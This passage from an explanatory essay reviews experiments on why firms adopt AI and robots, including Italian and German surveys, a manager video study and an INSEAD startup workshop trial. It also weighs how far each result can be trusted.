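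If so, the figure of 0.704 is probably too high. The calculation assumes that the information changed a firm's plans only by changing its forecast of what rivals would do. But a firm may also take its rivals' robots as evidence that robots are a good investment. It could then change its plans without changing that forecast, and the calculation would count this as a reaction to rivals.

The lack of an effect on AI plans makes some sense if firms were learning from their competitors. Some Italian firms have used robots heavily for decades, so a competitor's use of robots is fair evidence that they are profitable. Most AI users had adopted it only recently and many were still experimenting, so, as in an informational cascade, the number of users is little evidence of whether any of them made money from it. Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms were cautious because AI was new, and add that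 AI plans were already common, which left less room for an increase.

The robot result needs some caution. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the information had no effect, and a strict correction for testing two technologies doubles that figure to about 6%. The researchers registered their study, *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen 2025), only after analysing the first round of answers, so they had not committed to a particular test beforehand. Firms that received the information had also given more accurate "first" estimates than the others, which suggests that some went back and corrected them. The researchers therefore replaced the estimates with predictions from a model. However, the two groups did not differ in their current use of technology, which the survey had asked about before it supplied any information.

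Firms that plan to buy robots by 2027 may also not end up buying them. The registered design includes a second survey of the same firms about 12 months later, and Cullen and colleagues hope to link the answers to tax and customs records that would show which firms bought from robot suppliers.

Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, gave randomly chosen firms in a large German survey information about documented productivity gains from AI and about adoption rates in their industry. Their estimates of AI's potential rose, whether they had started out optimistic or sceptical. A year later, AI adoption was more likely at firms where the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions.

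The firms became more optimistic but no more certain. Under the theory of waiting, more optimism should still lead some firms to adopt sooner. In the earlier example, an automation costs 100 and saves either 16 or 6 a year, and waiting is worth 17 more than investing now. If good news raises both possible savings by 2, the firm is as unsure as before, but waiting is worth only about 6 more. If the news raises both by 4, the firm should invest at once. Such news therefore prompts only firms that were already close to adopting, and only if it reaches someone with a say in the decision.

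The firms in Menkhoff's experiment also reacted directly to the figures on their competitors. Those that already used AI cut their prices. This fits the argument from profit, since a firm with lower costs can charge more than it needs to only until it learns that its rivals' costs have fallen too. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more hopeful about their own business. Fear of falling behind should have made them less hopeful, so they probably took the news as a sign that they could still gain from AI. Both the Italian and German results indicate that firms learn from their rivals' adoption, and the price cuts are the best experimental evidence that it also puts pressure on them.

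The German study's weakness is that it randomized who got the information but not who had authority. Respondents with a lot of authority may, for example, more often own small firms, which may find AI easier to adopt for other reasons. The comparison between informed and uninformed firms among high-authority respondents is sound, but it does not show that giving other respondents more authority would make their firms adopt AI.

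### News about job losses

A manager may know that AI pays and still not want it. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, tested how managers respond to news about jobs. They recruited about 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who supervised at least one employee, and showed each of them one of three videos, about two minutes long. Chance decided which:

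- 40% saw neutral facts about the big AI companies.
- 30% saw a summary of research showing that AI raises productivity.
- 30% saw a summary of research showing that AI can displace workers.

The managers then rated, from 1 to 5, statements about whether they would adopt AI, recommend it or change the size of their staff.

The video on displacement lowered managers' intention to adopt or recommend AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, enough to put about two thirds of them below the neutral group's average, instead of half. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, and the data rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

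The managers probably ignored the productivity video because they already believed it. More than 70% had a positive view of AI before they saw anything, and about three quarters said their teams used it at least weekly. The video did make managers more willing to recommend AI if their teams used it little, they had less technical authority, or their executives gave it less support. This agrees with the Italian result, where information had the most effect on the firms with the most to learn.

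The reaction to the displacement video is harder to explain. An owner who learns that a program can do people's work has more reason to buy it, so managers who cared only about profit should have become more enthusiastic about AI. The managers in the study may have sided with their staff or worried about their own jobs. But Merritt and colleagues also found that managers who saw this video planned for fewer staff, by about 0.2 standard deviations, which people protecting their teams would not do. Enthusiasm for AI and planned staffing both fell more among managers who had expected to hire. Perhaps the video made managers cautious about any change. Seeing smaller benefits in AI explained part of the drop in enthusiasm, and seeing larger risks explained about as much. None of the beliefs the researchers measured accounted for the drop in staffing plans.

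The design probably exaggerates the effect. The managers answered minutes after seeing the video, they could guess what the study was about, and nobody checked what they did afterwards. They came from Prolific, an online panel that pays people to answer surveys, and received $4.40 each. People falsely claiming to be managers should be rarer here than false chief executives in paid surveys, because supervisors are far more common, but the study relied on respondents' own answers about whether they supervised anyone.

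The video experiment gives good evidence that the way people talk about AI affects how managers feel about it, but weaker evidence that this slows adoption. The managers lost nothing by giving a cautious answer, whereas in Sialkot the workers had money at stake and researchers observed what the firms did.

### Finding where the tool fits

*Mapping AI into Production* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, studies what they call the "mapping problem", the difficulty of finding out where and how AI creates value in a particular firm. The study used an online programme for startups run by INSEAD, a business school, in which 515 young companies took part in late 2025. All of them had AI tools and wanted to use them.

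An invoice process with eight steps shows why the search is hard. A firm can automate any combination of the steps, which makes more than 250 possibilities, but trying one step at a time tests only eight of those possibilities. If the changes are profitable only when made together, all eight trials may show little gain even though an untested combination is very profitable. People also tend to start with what they know, so they ask how AI could speed up the task in front of them.

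Every startup received about $25,000 in credits for AI services and partner tools, along with weekly three-hour technical classes. The two groups differed in what they were taught in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 startups in the control group learned standard methods for founders, such as how to define a typical customer and test an idea cheaply, while the 255 in the treatment group studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI (Buteau, *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*).

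One of these companies, FazeShift, collects payment on unpaid invoices. The usual process has eight steps in which clerks move figures between a spreadsheet, an accounting program and a bank's website. FazeShift had AI carry out the whole process and kept people only for the exceptions, much the same redesign that the invoice office would need. If AI had only drafted the reminder emails, clerks would still have been copying figures.

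Startups that attended these workshops reported 8.8 uses of AI on average, 44% more than the control group's 6.1. The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy. Both groups used AI about equally for research and drafting text. The startups that attended also completed 12% more tasks, were 11 percentage points more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They said they needed 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for staff did not change.

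Both groups had the same tools and technical training, so these can't explain the difference. Nielsen notes in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the gains were not limited to founders with technical backgrounds or to startups that were already ahead. The most natural explanation for the rise in uses is that the startups had lacked ideas about where to use AI.

### How solid the revenue figure is

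Nearly doubling revenue in about ten weeks is a remarkable result for an hour of case studies a week, but it deserves less trust than the rise in uses for several reasons.

Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, registered three main outcomes for their experiment: the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the startup was still operating six months later. The index is based on whether a startup has launched a product, has customers, has any revenue and has raised investment. The amount of revenue was a secondary outcome. Researchers who examine many secondary outcomes are likely to find a large difference in one of them by chance, so the revenue result deserves less weight than a result for a main outcome.

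Revenue also rose most at the 90th percentile and above, which is about 25 startups in the treatment group. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme, with four paying customers. If, for example, the average startup in the control group earned $3,000, a treatment group of 255 earning 1.9 times as much would take in about $690,000 more than it would at the control group's average. Seventeen startups like this one could account for that difference, even if the other 238 gained nothing. If random assignment had put five or six of the most promising startups in the other group, the ratio could have been very different.

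A blog post drafted with AI help, *The Mapping Problem* (thinkingaides), mentions a chart in the paper in which 48.1% of the control group and 46.6% of the treatment group had revenue. The post doesn't make clear which date the chart covers, but it is probably the end of the programme, since only about a third of the startups had revenue when they joined. If so, the workshops did not help more startups to earn revenue, and the whole revenue gain came from some startups earning much more. That is hard to reconcile with the rise in paying customers, unless some of those customers had signed up but not yet paid.

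A further estimate, which Buteau reports, puts the gain from each additional use of AI at 26% more revenue. It looks like separate support but is close to the same number in another form. The treatment group had 2.7 more uses, and

1.26^2.7 ≈ 1.87

which is the original ratio of 1.9. The estimate also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by adding uses of AI. They may have taught other things. One of the case studies was about Ranger, whose founder sold software testing as a manual service from the first day, automated it later, and put off raising money until the end. A founder who copied that plan would earn revenue sooner and ask for less investment without using any more AI. Both are among the experiment's main results.

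The remaining doubts concern the data. The startups reported their own progress every week while competing for $100,000 in funding. At registration Kim and colleagues had 585 startups enrolled, but the results cover only 515. The loss of the other 70 could bias the comparison if some left because of the workshops, but not if they all left before learning which workshops they would attend. Only about 1.6% left later, evenly across the groups, but losing even a handful could change a result that depends on two dozen startups. The survival result was not due until mid-2026, after the paper appeared.

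The finding on customers is more reliable. With groups of this size, the share of startups with paying customers would vary by about 4 percentage points between groups by chance, and the measured difference was 11. The finding also rests on many startups instead of a few. The count of AI uses is more reliable still, since it was a main outcome from the start and two people independently checked each reported use and removed duplicates. But it doesn't measure how good the work was. The same blog post highlights a startup that used an AI agent to write plans for clinical trials with no expert to check them.

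The workshops thus very probably led startups to use AI more widely and helped some of them win customers. It is much less certain that they nearly doubled revenue, and the experiment does not show that they would have that effect at an established company. The typical startup in the programme had four people, so its founder could change how everyone worked within days. It also had no long-serving staff whose routines would be disrupted, unlike the older American factories whose productivity fell after they adopted AI.

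### Information, incentives and knowing where to start

| Experiment | What the researchers supplied | What followed | Obstacle it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, India | Free consulting | Productivity up 17% in a year | Information, though consultants also gave practical help |
| Atkin and colleagues, Pakistan | A free die, then a bonus for two workers | Little use for 15 months, more after the bonus | Incentives |
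| Cullen and colleagues, Italy | Rivals' true adoption rate | More plans for robots, no clear change for AI | Information about rivals |
| Menkhoff, Germany | Figures on AI's gains and rivals' use | More adoption after a year where the respondent had authority | Information |
| Merritt and colleagues, US and Britain | Evidence that AI displaces workers | Weaker intentions to adopt or recommend AI | Incentives, or caution about change |
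| *Mapping AI into Production*, worldwide | Examples of firms reorganised around AI | 44% more uses, more customers | Knowing where to apply the tool |

Information influenced people in India, Italy and Germany who had something to learn, but not the average American or British manager, who already thought well of AI. By late 2026 most large firms use AI in some form, so general evidence that it is profitable will probably persuade few of them to do more. The startups did not need persuading either, but they lacked examples specific enough to copy. The same may be true of the many executives who say their firm uses AI but has seen no effect on productivity.

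The bonus in Sialkot is the clearest case of an incentive affecting adoption, because the researchers changed the incentive itself. A small change was enough, which is encouraging for owners, but the workers there lost only some speed for a while. The invoice office would be asking eight of its clerks to help eliminate their own jobs, and a month's pay would be poor compensation for that.

Removing one obstacle may also do nothing if another remains. Suppose the invoice office's owner doubts the supplier's figures and its clerks refuse to explain their unwritten rules. Good figures alone would fail because the redesign would stall without the clerks' help, and a bonus for the clerks alone would fail because the owner would see no reason to start. Researchers who tried each remedy on a separate group of such offices would find that neither worked, and might conclude that neither doubt nor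 conflict was to blame. They would need a third group that received both remedies to see that both obstacles mattered.
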